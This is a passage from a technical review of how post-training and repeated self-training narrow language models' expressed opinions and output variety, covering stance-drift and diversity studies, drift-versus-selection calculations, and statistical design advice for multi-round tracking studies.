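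In another part of the study, PPO also had a large effect on models first fine-tuned on Alpaca, raising opposition by 0.36 on average, compared with 0.27 for DPO. The paper prints identical drift magnitudes for Llama and Qwen, so at least one set is presumably wrong, and the figures need checking.

### What DPO's β does

PPO and DPO both have a setting called β that controls how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. A larger β here means a stronger penalty, so it is the inverse of the β in the earlier formula for the ideal result of preference optimisation. For each pair of answers, DPO minimises

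loss = −log σ(β × margin)

σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The margin is how much training has raised the log-odds of the preferred answer against the rejected one. The loss falls to 0.1 when β × margin reaches about 2.25. With β = 1, this means the odds must grow by a factor of about 9.5, but with β = 0.1 the margin must be 22.5, and the odds must grow by a factor of about 6 billion. A smaller β therefore lets the model move further from where it started.

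Bhatia and colleagues correctly write that larger values of β keep the model closer to its starting point in PPO, but they write the reverse for DPO. They report that an experiment with several values confirmed their DPO claim. Incomplete training may explain that result, since the first updates are proportional to β and a small value can slow them. But the DPO objective implies that a developer who wants to limit drift should raise β.

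### Why a change in mean stance may not be narrowing

Drift magnitude measures shifts in stance directly, but narrowing has to be inferred from it. A topic's mean stance can stay at 50% support and 50% oppose while the model goes from giving divided answers to every question to taking a fixed position on each, supporting on some and opposing on others. Pooled entropy can also stay the same in this case.

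The inference is safe only when the mean comes close to 100% for one stance, because the answers to individual questions must then nearly all take that stance too. For example, using DPO to train Llama to support abortion lowered the neutral share of its abortion answers by 86 percentage points and raised the support share by 84. At least 86% of the probability must therefore have been on neutral before this round, and at least 84% on support afterward. The answers were concentrated on one stance both times, so DPO shifted them a long way but had little room to narrow them.

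The five answers per question could show how much a model varies on a single question, though any entropy estimate from so few answers is biased. The published results give only the averages.

### Loss of variety at each stage of Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues measured variety directly in 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3: the base model, three stages each of the Think and Instruct lines, and six RL-Zero models. They collected 16 answers per prompt from each checkpoint on 15 tasks, including mathematics, programming, summaries, stories and contested questions. For the Think models, they removed the written reasoning and compared only the final answers.

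The main measure is the average distance in meaning between pairs of answers to the same prompt. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's distance, averaged over the tasks.

| | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7% | 93% |

The Instruct line's −38% is the net result of two rounds of fine-tuning, because its fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model. The first round cut variety to 38% of the base level, and the second raised it to 62%. So a training round can restore variety as well as remove it. Karouzos and colleagues think the recovery came from broader data. Two models wrote the Think examples, while the Instruct examples came from more sources, including three generations of GPT models.

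Measuring each drop as a percentage of the base level also makes later stages look less important, because they have less variety left to remove. In the Instruct line, DPO removed 23 percentage points, which was 37% of the variety left before that stage. The equivalent share in the Think line was about 11%.

The sampling settings probably don't explain losses this large, because they lowered the base model's average distance by only 11% compared with its recommended settings. But the researchers report this check only for the base model, and top-p can affect a more confident model more strongly.

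### Contested questions in Olmo 3

One of the 15 tasks uses 500 prompts from PRISM, which is also the source of the stance study's questions. Both Olmo lines lost 78% of their variety on this task.

| PRISM | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance in meaning, Think | 0.408 | 0.100 | 0.089 | 0.091 |
| Distance in meaning, Instruct | 0.408 | 0.141 | 0.096 | 0.090 |
| Contradiction score, Think | 1.09 | 1.04 | 1.07 | 1.04 |
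| Contradiction score, Instruct | 1.09 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Most of the loss had occurred by the end of SFT in both lines. The average across all tasks doesn't show this for the Instruct line, because that line kept more of its variety on summaries and mathematics until DPO. By the Vendi score, the 16 answers to a PRISM prompt were equivalent to 4.6 different answers before post-training and 1.6 at the end of either line.

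The final Think model's answers had become much closer in meaning, but their contradiction score stayed above 1, which means that contradictions still outweighed implications. The answers may have taken opposite stances in similar terms, or contradicted each other only on side issues.

Karouzos and colleagues interpret the Instruct model's drop below 1 as a sign that its stances had become more uniform. But on WildBench, the other task they classify as testing value pluralism, the model scored 1.05, almost the same as the base model's 1.06. Neither measure identifies which views disappeared, so stance labels would be needed to determine whether the model's stances became more uniform.

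The researchers also tested whether the Think models' answers were alike because the models reason before answering. They suppressed the reasoning by inserting an empty reasoning block. On PRISM, the final model's distance rose only from 0.091 to 0.102, so the loss doesn't depend on the reasoning step. On summaries of Reddit posts, the distance doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353, although the researchers claim that no task recovered. The summaries also got worse. A judge model preferred them to the reference summaries 12.5% of the time, down from 38%.

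### How much of the loss is lost mistakes?

Some of the variety in a base model's answers comes from mistakes, so Karouzos and colleagues also measured the distance between correct answers on six tasks with checkable results. If training only removed wrong answers, that distance would stay the same.

The published averages for the base model and the final Instruct model show how the calculation works on four of the tasks:

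| Task | Distance among all answers | Distance among correct answers | Share of the fall that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting instructions (IFEval) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

On GSM8K, the distance fell by 0.094 among all answers and by 0.061 among correct ones, so the drop in mistakes can't explain about 65% of the fall. On HumanEval, the drop in mistakes can explain nearly all of the fall.

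The researchers' own shares give the same order of tasks, with 57% to 64% for the mathematics tasks and under 10% for HumanEval. But they report 38% for MBPP, while their averages imply 62%. There is also a selection problem, because measuring the distance among correct answers requires at least two of them for the same prompt. The data for a weak base model therefore come mainly from problems that are easy for it, and easy problems may allow less variety.

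Contested questions have no answer key, so researchers can't make this split for them, and a judge's preference is not a substitute. GPT-4.1 mini preferred the final Think and Instruct answers on PRISM to the base model's more than 90% of the time, but an answer can win because it is clearer or more complete. That doesn't show that the views it leaves out are mistaken. Researchers could remove incoherent or off-topic answers and measure the variety in the rest. This would separate a loss of nonsense from a loss of intelligible answers, but it wouldn't settle which intelligible views deserve to be kept.

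### Why reinforcement learning can make a model more confident

Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, proposes a mechanism by which reinforcement learning concentrates a model's probabilities. At each step, a language model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, called features, and its last layer turns the features into a score for every token. The argument then goes as follows:

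1. The model samples an answer and receives a positive reward.
2. Training raises the scores of the sampled tokens and lowers the scores of the others.
3. The last layer is shared by all texts, so the update also changes the scores elsewhere. Part of this effect is proportional to the similarity between the two sets of features.
4. If that similarity is never negative, this part of the update raises the sampled token's score the most in every other text too, whatever the subject.
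5. The model mostly samples tokens that it already considers likely, so rewards strengthen its existing preferences.

The fourth step depends on features being similar, and Tomihari found that they are. Their cosine similarity averaged 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, and all measured values were positive. The rest of the update depends on how training changes the features and can distinguish better between texts. In the experiments, entropy fell below the fine-tuned model's level during reinforcement learning.

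However, the argument describes single updates, which can cancel out. Suppose a model answers "more" 50% of the time and "fewer" 20% of the time, and every answer earns the same reward. In arbitrary units, the score for "more" rises by 0.5 when the model samples it and falls by 0.5 when it doesn't. The score for "fewer" rises by 0.8 when the model samples it and falls by 0.2 when it doesn't. The average change is zero for both. Systematic narrowing therefore requires likely answers to earn higher rewards than unlikely ones. They tend to in mathematics, but on immigration it depends on which answers the reward model scores higher. Chance imbalances in small batches can also push a model towards one answer, even when rewards are equal.

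A model can also become more confident about tokens without expressing fewer opinions. In Olmo 3, reinforcement learning had a small average effect on variety of meaning, and the direction of the effect differed between the model lines. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the Think line had little variety left to lose, and that training without a penalty for moving away from the starting model let it recover some answers that earlier stages had suppressed. But the effect was large where the reward strongly favoured one kind of solution, as on GSM8K, where reinforcement learning reduced the Instruct line's variety by 37% of the base level.

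The RL-Zero models kept 95% of the base model's variety on PRISM, probably because reinforcement learning barely changed how they answer opinion questions. Most of them were rewarded for mathematics, code or following instructions, and the judge preferred their PRISM answers to the base model's only 52% to 63% of the time. A reward model that scores opinions could have a very different effect.

### Data or method?

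The best evidence that training data matters comes from experiments by Bhatia and colleagues, who changed the data and kept the method at both stages. Changing the fine-tuning dataset changed which stance a model adopted. With DPO, support for immigration rose by 0.02 after training on UltraFeedback and by 0.53 after training on the constructed pairs that favoured support. Preference optimisation can therefore change a model's values, but ordinary preference data mostly doesn't reward changing them.

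This evidence is about shifts. The case that data causes the loss of variety is weaker, because nobody has run the corresponding experiment on Olmo 3. Its two lines differ in both data and starting point, since one was fine-tuned from the base model and the other from a model that had already narrowed. Examples from only two models plausibly leave less variety than examples from many. Testing this would require fine-tuning the same base model on the same prompts and varying only the number of models that wrote the answers.

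The order of the stages also matters, because SFT comes first, when there is the most variety to remove. DPO removed much more from the Instruct line, which still had some variety left. Neither study applied DPO directly to a base model, so we can't tell from them how the two methods would compare from the same starting point.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that data determines when variety disappears but not how much remains, because both lines finished at a similar level. Two lines are weak evidence for a shared minimum, especially when one reused the other's fine-tuned model and both drew their DPO prompts from the same pool.

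## What happens when a model is trained repeatedly on its own or simulated output?

When a model trains on its own answers, an opinion that drops out of one round may be missing from the data for the next. An opinion can drop out by chance, when a limited sample of answers omits it, or because some step in the loop keeps certain answers more often than others. Biologists call these two processes drift and selection, and *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) applies both ideas to text.

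### Drift: losing opinions by chance

Suppose a model is equally likely to answer "more" or "fewer" to the question about immigration. In each round it gives n answers, and training sets its new probabilities to the shares in those answers. With n = 10, the answers split five to five only about a quarter of the time. If six are "more", the model starts the next round with a 60% chance of answering "more", and further training has no tendency to return that probability to 50%.

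If p is the current share of "more" and p′ is the share after the next round, then

average of p′ = p

variance of p′ = p(1 − p) / n

A convenient measure of spread here is Simpson diversity, the chance that two independent answers differ. With two possible answers it equals 2p(1 − p). Its expected value after the round is 2p(1 − p) minus twice the variance, which gives

expected diversity after a round = current diversity × (1 − 1/n)

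The same factor applies with any number of options. After ten rounds, about 90% of the diversity remains with 100 answers per round, but only 35% remains with ten.

Real training usually moves a model only part of the way towards the sampled answers. If it moves the model a fraction α of the way, each round multiplies diversity by 1 − α²/n, where n is the number of answers sampled per question. A model that gives one answer per question and moves a tenth of the way towards it therefore loses 1% of its diversity per round, the same as a model that refits completely to 100 answers per question.

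Drift has no preferred direction, so the average share of "more" over many runs of the same loop stays at 50%, even as each run gradually approaches 0% or 100%. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) gives the general result that a loop with no outside data ends with a single outcome, and each outcome's chance of being the last one equals its starting share. A researcher who averaged the answers from several runs before calculating entropy could entirely miss the loss of variety within each run.

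Rare opinions tend to disappear first. An opinion with a 5% share has a 60% chance of not appearing among ten answers, and a 0.6% chance of not appearing among 100. In this simple model, an opinion missing from the sample can never return. In a language model it may return, because the model still gives the missing answer some probability and may recover it from what it learned on related questions.

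### Selection: keeping some answers more often

Many loops filter or score the answers before training on them. If "more" passes the filter 1.2 times as often as "fewer", the odds of "more" grow by a factor of 1.2 each round. After ten rounds the odds are 6.2 to 1, so the share of "more" has risen from 50% to about 86%.

| Rounds | Diversity left: drift, 100 answers | Diversity left: drift, 10 answers | Diversity left: selection | Share of the favoured opinion under selection |
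|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 90% | 99% | 55% |
| 5 | 95% | 59% | 82% | 71% |
| 10 | 90% | 35% | 48% | 86% |
| 20 | 82% | 12% | 10% | 97% |

Sampling more answers slows drift but does not weaken selection. Selection also pushes every run in the same direction, so repeating the loop with different random seeds can help distinguish it from drift.

Selection can increase diversity at first. If the favoured opinion starts at 10%, it reaches 41% after ten rounds, and entropy rises from 0.47 to 0.98 bits. By round 30, the opinion's share is 96% and entropy has fallen to 0.23 bits. Researchers who stopped measuring after ten rounds would have reported that the model was becoming more pluralistic.

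The effect of filtering model output before training on it depends on what the filter favours. Riis proves, for simple models that predict each word from the few words before it, that republishing whatever the models write removes the longer patterns in a body of text. Selecting text for quality or novelty can preserve those patterns. The proof doesn't cover opinions, but a filter that favoured rare views could plausibly slow their loss.

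### Where the sharpening came from in a five-round test

Ordinary training settings can have the effect of selection. In the self-training experiment by Sumit and colleagues, the mean entropy per token of the model's own answers fell 60% over four rounds, from 0.293 to 0.117 nats.

Self-training doesn't have to do this. Each sampled answer y pushes the model's parameters in the direction that makes y more likely, which is the gradient of log p(y). Averaging these pushes over answers drawn from the model's own distribution gives

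Σ p(y) ∇ log p(y) = Σ ∇ p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇ 1 = 0

The probabilities always add up to 1, so the pushes cancel out on average, just as the average stays unchanged in the drift calculation. Random variation can still cause drift, but nothing systematically pushes the model towards the most likely answer.

The standard loop broke the conditions for this argument in two ways. It sampled with a top-p of 0.95, which removes unlikely tokens from the training data. It also trained on every answer twice, and by the second pass the answer is no longer a fresh draw from the updated model. Sumit and colleagues changed these settings separately and together:

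| Loop | Entropy left after four rounds | Number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Top-p 0.95, two passes (standard) | 40% | 3 |
| No top-p, two passes | 54% | 1 |
| Top-p 0.95, two passes over half the answers | 60% | 3 |
| Top-p 0.95, one pass | 79% | 3 |
| No top-p, one pass | 101% | 1 |

The loop with half the answers took as many training steps as the loop with one pass, so less training can't fully explain why one pass preserved more entropy. Top-p sampling removed more variety as the model grew more confident, keeping 81% of the model's entropy at the start and 64% after five rounds.

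All the questions were factual, but the argument about gradients doesn't depend on whether an answer is correct, so it should hold for opinions too. The amount of sharpening may differ.

The model's answers to other questions changed even when the entropy of the answers it generated in the training loop stayed flat. The researchers adjusted the starting model so that its confidence on a separate multiple-choice test matched its accuracy. After five rounds of the loop with flat entropy, its confidence was 7 percentage points below its accuracy. A study of opinions would therefore have to test survey answers directly, even if the model's generated training text looks as varied as before.

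### Reusing a random seed

Software that samples from a language model generates its random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same numbers. Researchers often fix the seed to make an experiment repeatable. Liu and Han (2026) found in *Break Step* that fixing the seed can greatly speed up the loss of variety in a self-training loop.

They had small base models continue passages from Wikipedia, trained a fresh copy of each base model on 2,100 of the continuations, and repeated this for at least three rounds. Their sampling software, vLLM, draws a random number for every candidate token and picks the token with the highest ratio of probability to random number, so a small number favours a token. When one seed applies to a whole batch, every text in the batch gets the same random numbers at the same position.

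The table gives the share of four-word sequences that were unique after three rounds. This share was at least 0.98 at the start in every case.

| One seed for the whole batch | Same seeds in every round | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.152 | 0.051 |
| Yes | No | 0.955 | 0.981 |
| No | Yes | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| No | No | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The rapid loss required both conditions. If a token has probability p and its random number is x, it wins in about this share of a batch:

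share of wins = exp(−x(1 − p) / p)

A token with probability p = 20% and random number x = 0.1 is chosen 67% of the time. If training moves the model halfway towards that share, p rises to 44%. Using the same random number again raises p to 66% and then 80% in the next two rounds, whereas a new one would favour some other token. Reusing the seed therefore acts like selection, because it repeatedly favours a token that was first favoured by chance.

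Training also made part of the change persist. When Liu and Han gave each text its own seed after three rounds of the rapid loop, StableLM-2-1.6B recovered most of its variety, with a unique share of 0.82. But the phrase that had filled every earlier sample still appeared in 46% of the new samples.

These results concern wording, and the effect did not appear at a temperature of 0.7. The measure also failed to detect incoherence. Three of the eight models became incoherent even with separate seeds, but their unique share stayed high because their nonsensical outputs all differed.

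For opinions, the simplest problem arises before any training. If a researcher sends the same question 100 times with the same seed, all 100 answers can be identical. The measured entropy is then zero, even if the model's answers would vary widely with different seeds. In a self-training loop, those 100 answers would also count as only one in the drift calculation. Liu and Han found signs of this duplication in the released data of a peer-reviewed study, whose script sent 64 identical prompts at a time with shared seeds. In one round, three quarters of the texts occurred 54 to 60 times each.

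### Political lean over twenty rounds

Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence about political views in such a loop, in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*. They first fine-tuned a base model on human posts and had it write new ones. In each later round, they trained a base model on a pool of human and model-written posts, then added its output and some new human posts to the pool. Each round started from a fresh base model, chosen at random from four with 1 to 2 billion parameters, so only text passed from one round to the next.

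For the political test, the human posts were tweets by US senators. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, rated their political lean, and the researchers built five datasets in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the tweets came from the left-wing half. They then followed the average lean of the generated tweets and found three patterns:

- When the human tweets leaned strongly left or strongly right, the lean became weaker.
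- When they leaned moderately left, the lean became stronger.
- When they leaned moderately right, the lean reversed.

The loop may pull tweets towards a point slightly left of neutral, wherever they start, which would explain all of these results. The paper doesn't test this, and Llama's ratings may themselves lean left or right, which would move the apparent neutral point.

The distribution of tweets suggests narrowing as well as a shift in the average. Neutral tweets became more common and extreme ones on both sides became rarer, while the shares of moderately left-wing and right-wing tweets stayed about the same. Most of the neutral tweets were still about politics. Entropy could still rise or fall, because replacing tweets from a common extreme position with ones from a rare neutral position can make the distribution more even. Because the models wrote tweets instead of answering questions,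 the results don't show how divided any one model would be about a particular policy.

### When people are part of the loop

A chatbot's users may adopt some of its opinions, and developers may later train models on what those users write. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop can reduce the diversity of human beliefs and entrench false ones.

Their mathematical model has one AI adviser and a group of users who all estimate the same unknown quantity. Users make their own observations and report their beliefs to the adviser, which combines them and returns the result. The users treat the result as independent evidence, although it already contains their own beliefs, and so they count the same evidence again in every round. Beliefs never settle on the truth if

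number of users × adviser's trust in each user × each user's trust in the adviser > 1

A trust of 1 means giving another's belief full weight. With 100 users, trust just above 0.1 in both directions between the adviser and each user meets the condition. The condition is harder to meet than it looks, because the adviser may trust each user less as the group grows. Questions of value may have no true answer, so the part of the argument that applies to them is that double counting can build up shared overconfidence.

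Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano and another acting as an expert authority. Each copy held a written opinion on a topic from an online debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In every round, the authority summarised all the opinions, and the copies read the summary and revised their own. On all four topics, the opinions converged near one end of the scale. In one run, the opinions started in two camps and were tightly concentrated after 200 rounds.

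This simulation stored the opinions in prompts, so no model's parameters changed. The instructions also told the copies how much to trust the authority. The simulation therefore shows how one model revises opinions under these instructions, and the copies may partly have been returning to that model's usual view. The opinions also ended up somewhere different from those in the study by Kovač and colleagues, where tweets moved towards neutral, so a loop can evidently reduce the range of opinions with or without making them more moderate.

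The third part of the study uses WildChat, a dataset of about 838,000 real conversations between 167,000 users and versions of ChatGPT over a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts in users' messages, selected those related to morality, politics or religion, and measured how far apart they were in a tree of related concepts. By this measure, diversity fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users.

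The researchers also tested whether the trend turned downward when the site switched to a new version of a model. It did at all three switches they could test, although other measures of diversity gave weaker or mixed results for one of the switches. Among the most active 1% of users, the estimated effect of new versions was negative on all six measures but statistically significant on only two.

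These measures track which subjects users mention, not which side they take. Someone who argues for and against abortion can get the same score as someone who argues only against it. The timing of the drops also can't show that training on users' beliefs caused them, since people may use a new version for different tasks. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they don't know why the drops occurred.

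### Training on simulated social scenes

A model can also generate training data by acting out how its advice would affect people. In *Self-Alignment of Large Language Models via Monopolylogue-based Social Scene Simulation*, Pang, Tang and colleagues (2024) introduce a system for this called MATRIX. A monopolylogue is a play in which one performer takes every part, and in MATRIX one language model does so:

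1. The model writes a first answer to a user's request.
2. It invents the people and objects that the answer could affect, and acts out how each person responds.
3. As a "social modulator", it rejects actions that seem unrealistic, decides which characters learn of each action, and notes possible harms.
4. It summarises the scene, criticises its first answer in light of the summary, and writes a new one.
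5. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on the revised answers and on dialogues from the scenes.

Pang and colleagues report, based on 875 ratings, that people preferred a 13-billion-parameter model trained this way over GPT-4. The ratings measured how well the answers fit human values, not how varied the answers were.

Several of these steps could select for some outlooks over others. The model may leave out people whose concerns it rarely considers. It may reject behaviour that is normal in another culture as unrealistic, and its judgments of harm may count against one side of a moral dispute. The summary can drop a minority's objection, and the revision then reduces a scene with many viewpoints to one answer. Small differences in rejection rates would be enough to have this effect. If the model rejected 20% of the actions typical of one outlook and 4% of those typical of its rival,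 the rival's actions would survive 1.2 times as often, as in the calculation above.

The scenes could also broaden the answers, because an imagined neighbour or employee may raise a concern that the first answer ignored. Which effect is stronger is unknown, and no published study seems to have measured the spread of expressed values over several rounds of training on simulated scenes. The closest work on self-training in general is by Kovač and colleagues, who measured the lean of tweets but did not use simulated scenes or a revision step.

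### Mixing in human data

Fresh human answers can bring back opinions that the model has stopped giving and limit the effect of selection, though they don't remove its cause. Suppose the loop again favours "more" by a factor of 1.2, but 10% of each round's training answers come from an evenly divided public. The share of "more" then settles at about 77% instead of approaching 100%. With 50% human answers, it settles at about 54%.

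In experiments by Kovač and colleagues, the amount of human data needed to preserve variety of meaning depended on the source of the text. On one collection of tweets, variety hardly changed when models wrote one sixteenth of the new posts. It fell more when they wrote an eighth or a quarter, and the loss levelled off when they wrote about half. On Wikipedia text, variety fell most when models wrote an intermediate share, so more human data didn't always help.

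The researchers ran loops on 800 different groups of human texts and found that variety of meaning declined less when the original texts were of higher quality, and more when their wording was more varied. In loops that mixed Reddit, Twitter and Wikipedia, the properties of one source rarely affected the text generated for another. If opinions behave similarly, adding varied human opinions about immigration may do little to keep a model's answers about religion varied.

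Sumit and colleagues replaced half of each round's answers with reference answers from their trivia datasets. Over four rounds, the entropy of the model's own answers roughly tripled, and the model became underconfident. For questions of value, the equivalent of the reference answers would be a sample of human opinions. Supplying only one human answer per question could narrow the range of the model's answers, for the same reason that ordinary fine-tuning can.

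Entropy fell further when Sumit and colleagues filtered out the model's less confident answers. In a single run, 47% of the entropy remained after four rounds when they kept the more confident half of the answers, compared with 60% when they kept a random half. On questions of value, such a filter would favour whatever the model already tends to say.

Training on synthetic data doesn't always narrow a model's output. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compared 105 models, including two versions of DeepSeek's V3. V3-0324, which its developers had trained on the output of a related model, gave the same word in all eight attempts in over a third of the categories tested. A later version, V3.2, also had synthetic data in its training history but was among the most divergent models in the study. The developers changed much else between these versions, so the comparison can't show which change caused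 the difference.

### Using several models

Different models can drift towards different answers, so a group may keep opinions that some of its members lose. If 16 models each start evenly divided between two answers and drift separately until each gives only one, the chance that they all end up giving the same answer is about 1 in 33,000. This protection disappears if the models share a bias, because selection then moves them all in the same direction. Current models from different developers may well share biases, since Taubenfeld and colleagues found that they often recommend the same action.

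Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested groups of 1, 2, 4 and 16 small models over ten rounds. They divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among the models in each group, then pooled the models' output, shuffled it and divided it again for the next round. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts real text poorly. The single model did best at first but deteriorated quickly. The group of four had the best average over all ten rounds, while the group of 16 started badly and improved.

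Replacing 10% of the generated text with human text helped the single model most and reduced the differences between the groups, but it barely changed which group size was best. These results are about how well the models predict Wikipedia. Hodel and West didn't measure how varied the models' answers were, and a model can keep predicting such text well while its answers to moral questions become uniform.

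Pooling output can also spread a fault from one model to another. Liu and Han trained three models on a shared pool. When the seed was reused, two of the models collapsed into repeated phrases, which filled a growing share of the pool. At least 99.9% of every model's four-word sequences stayed unique when each text had its own seed.

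## How should a study that follows a model over several rounds be set up?

It is safer to choose the measure, the questions and the temperature before training starts, and to record these choices with a date. A researcher who makes them after seeing the answers can often find some combination in which the spread falls.

### The procedure in order

1. State which kind of narrowing is at issue. For a model that will simulate survey respondents, the main measure could be entropy or distance from a population. For a chatbot that gives advice, it could be persona spread or the number of views per answer. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* warns that covering human views, following a requested perspective and matching human frequencies can't substitute for one another. It helps to name one main measure, because ten independent tests at the usual 5% level have a 40% chance of producing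 at least one false alarm.

2. Fix the questions, each in several wordings and answer orders, and keep them out of the training data. Most should be contested, but the set also needs factual controls (how many days are in a week) and near-consensus ones (whether to brake for a pedestrian) to test whether the model understands the format.

3. Try the questions on the starting model, whose entropy may have no room to fall. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) put 20 OpinionQA questions to a model as five personas each, 50 times per combination. In 57 of the 100 combinations, all 50 answers were the same. A researcher who meets this problem can start from an earlier checkpoint or track exact log-odds, which still register a move from 99% to 99.99%.

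4. Choose the decoding settings: exact probabilities for closed questions, and a temperature of 1 without top-p for free text, with a separate random seed for every request. Lowering the temperature to reduce noise can backfire, as Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows. Suppose a model's probability of answering "true" varies evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. A temperature of zero rounds each probability to 0 or 1, and the variance between questions triples.

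5. Choose the judge model, check it against human labels, and keep one frozen copy to label all the rounds together.

6. Save every checkpoint. Bhatia and colleagues saved one every 100 steps on Alpaca and every 500 on WildChat, which is how they could tell that stances moved early in fine-tuning. They also gave the fine-tuned models standard tests of knowledge and reasoning and found no decline, so general damage to the models is an unlikely explanation for the new stances.

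7. Run everything on the same hardware and software. When Liu and Han repeated a self-training loop with identical seeds, the share of unique four-word sequences after three rounds changed by up to 0.017. Between two computing clusters it differed by up to 0.07.

### A comparison run on neutral data

Further training changes a model's answers even when the data has nothing to do with the questions. In Costa and Vicente's experiment, for example, harmless code did most of the damage to the stability of personas that insecure code did. A tracking study therefore needs comparison runs. These start from the same checkpoint and get the same number of steps, the same learning rate and examples of similar length, but the examples take no side on the tested questions. Recipes and programming help might do. The estimate is then

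effect of the data = change in the trained runs − change in the comparison runs

*Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) uses this design for grammar. It fine-tuned GPT-2 in three ways meant to change its preference for certain constructions and in a fourth way as a control, using five seeds for each. The training meant to strengthen the preference moved the score by 0.73 on average, and the control moved it by 0.03.

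Neutral data takes some care to find, because many of the neutral conversations in WildChat were refusals, and training a comparison model on those would teach it to decline requests. In a self-training study, the comparison model could train in every round on fresh answers from the starting model. It would then get as much synthetic text as the self-trained model, but would never train on answers from a model changed by earlier rounds.

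### Resample questions, not answers

Both checkpoints should answer the same questions, and the researcher should calculate the change on each question before averaging. For checkpoints A and B and n questions,

variance of the average change = [Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)] / n

Questions that split one checkpoint's answers tend to split the next one's too, so the covariance between their scores is usually positive. If both checkpoints have the same variance and their scores have a correlation of 0.5, comparing them question by question halves the variance of the average change. Miller recommends this wherever it is practical because it requires nothing extra. For three or more checkpoints, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends this idea with repeated-measures analysis of variance and mixed-effects models.

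A bootstrap gives the margin of error. The researcher draws n questions at random with replacement, keeps every answer to each drawn question at every checkpoint, recalculates the average change, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. Resampling individual answers instead would treat a hundred replies to one question as a hundred separate pieces of evidence, an error that *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) calls pseudoreplication. Resampling this way would also lower the entropy, since each resample tends to miss some rare answers.

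Questions on one topic aren't fully independent either. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, a benchmark of cultural values, give the standard correction from survey research:

design effect = 1 + ρ × (questions per topic − 1)

Here ρ is the correlation between questions on the same topic. With 50 questions on each of 11 topics, as in the study by Bhatia and colleagues, a ρ of 0.1 would give a design effect of 5.9, so the 550 questions would carry as much information as 93 independent ones. Eleven topics are also too few for the usual corrected standard errors, for which Didenko and colleagues cite a minimum of about 50 groups. A study of this size can either limit its claim to those 11 topics and resample questions within each, or add topics.

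Adding questions helps more than collecting more answers to each one. Didenko and colleagues cite an analysis by Žatuchin in which increasing the number of repeats from one to 20 raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365. Entropy is a partial exception, because having too few answers also biases its estimate.

### Why thousands of answers can't replace several runs

Two training runs on the same data can produce different models because the random seed changes details such as the order of the examples. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned models five times each, changing only the seed. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score of a small Llama model ranged from 0.73 to 0.82.

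To include this in the calculation, let r be the number of runs, n the number of questions and a the number of answers per question. Leaving out wording and order,

variance of the average change = R/r + Q/n + E/(r × n × a)

R is the variance between runs, Q is the variance between questions, and E is the noise from single answers. Suppose a study measures the share of answers that support a policy, and the change in this share has a standard deviation of 6 percentage points between runs (R = 36) and 10 between questions (Q = 100). Suppose also that E is 4,000.

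| Runs | Questions | Answers per question | Total answers per round | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 6.2 points |
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 20,000 | 6.1 points |
| 5 | 200 | 2 | 2,000 | 3.1 points |
| 5 | 200 | 10 | 10,000 | 2.8 points |

Collecting ten times as many answers from one run barely reduces the error, while spreading the original 2,000 answers over five runs halves it. With a single run, the researcher also can't estimate R. A standard error based on only the other two terms would be 0.8 points in the second row, so the study would report a margin of about 1.6 points when the true margin is about 12.

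*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends reducing each run to one number and comparing those numbers. Checkpoints don't count as extra runs. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) treats all checkpoints of one run as repeated measurements of that run.

Three runs are better than one, but still few. If all three trained runs narrow more than all three comparison runs, the lowest possible p-value from a two-sided permutation test is 0.10. With five of each, it is 0.008. Three runs also give only a rough estimate of how much results vary between runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained one configuration three times and estimated a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. Other measures hardly varied across the same three seeds, so the variation should be estimated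 separately for each measure.

### An invented case over three rounds

Every number in this case is invented. A developer trains a base model in three rounds: supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation, and more preference optimisation with new data. The study has five trained runs and five comparison runs, and the figures are averages over runs. All rows except the factual one refer to contested questions.

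| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised entropy | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Normalised entropy, comparison runs | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Normalised entropy, factual questions | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
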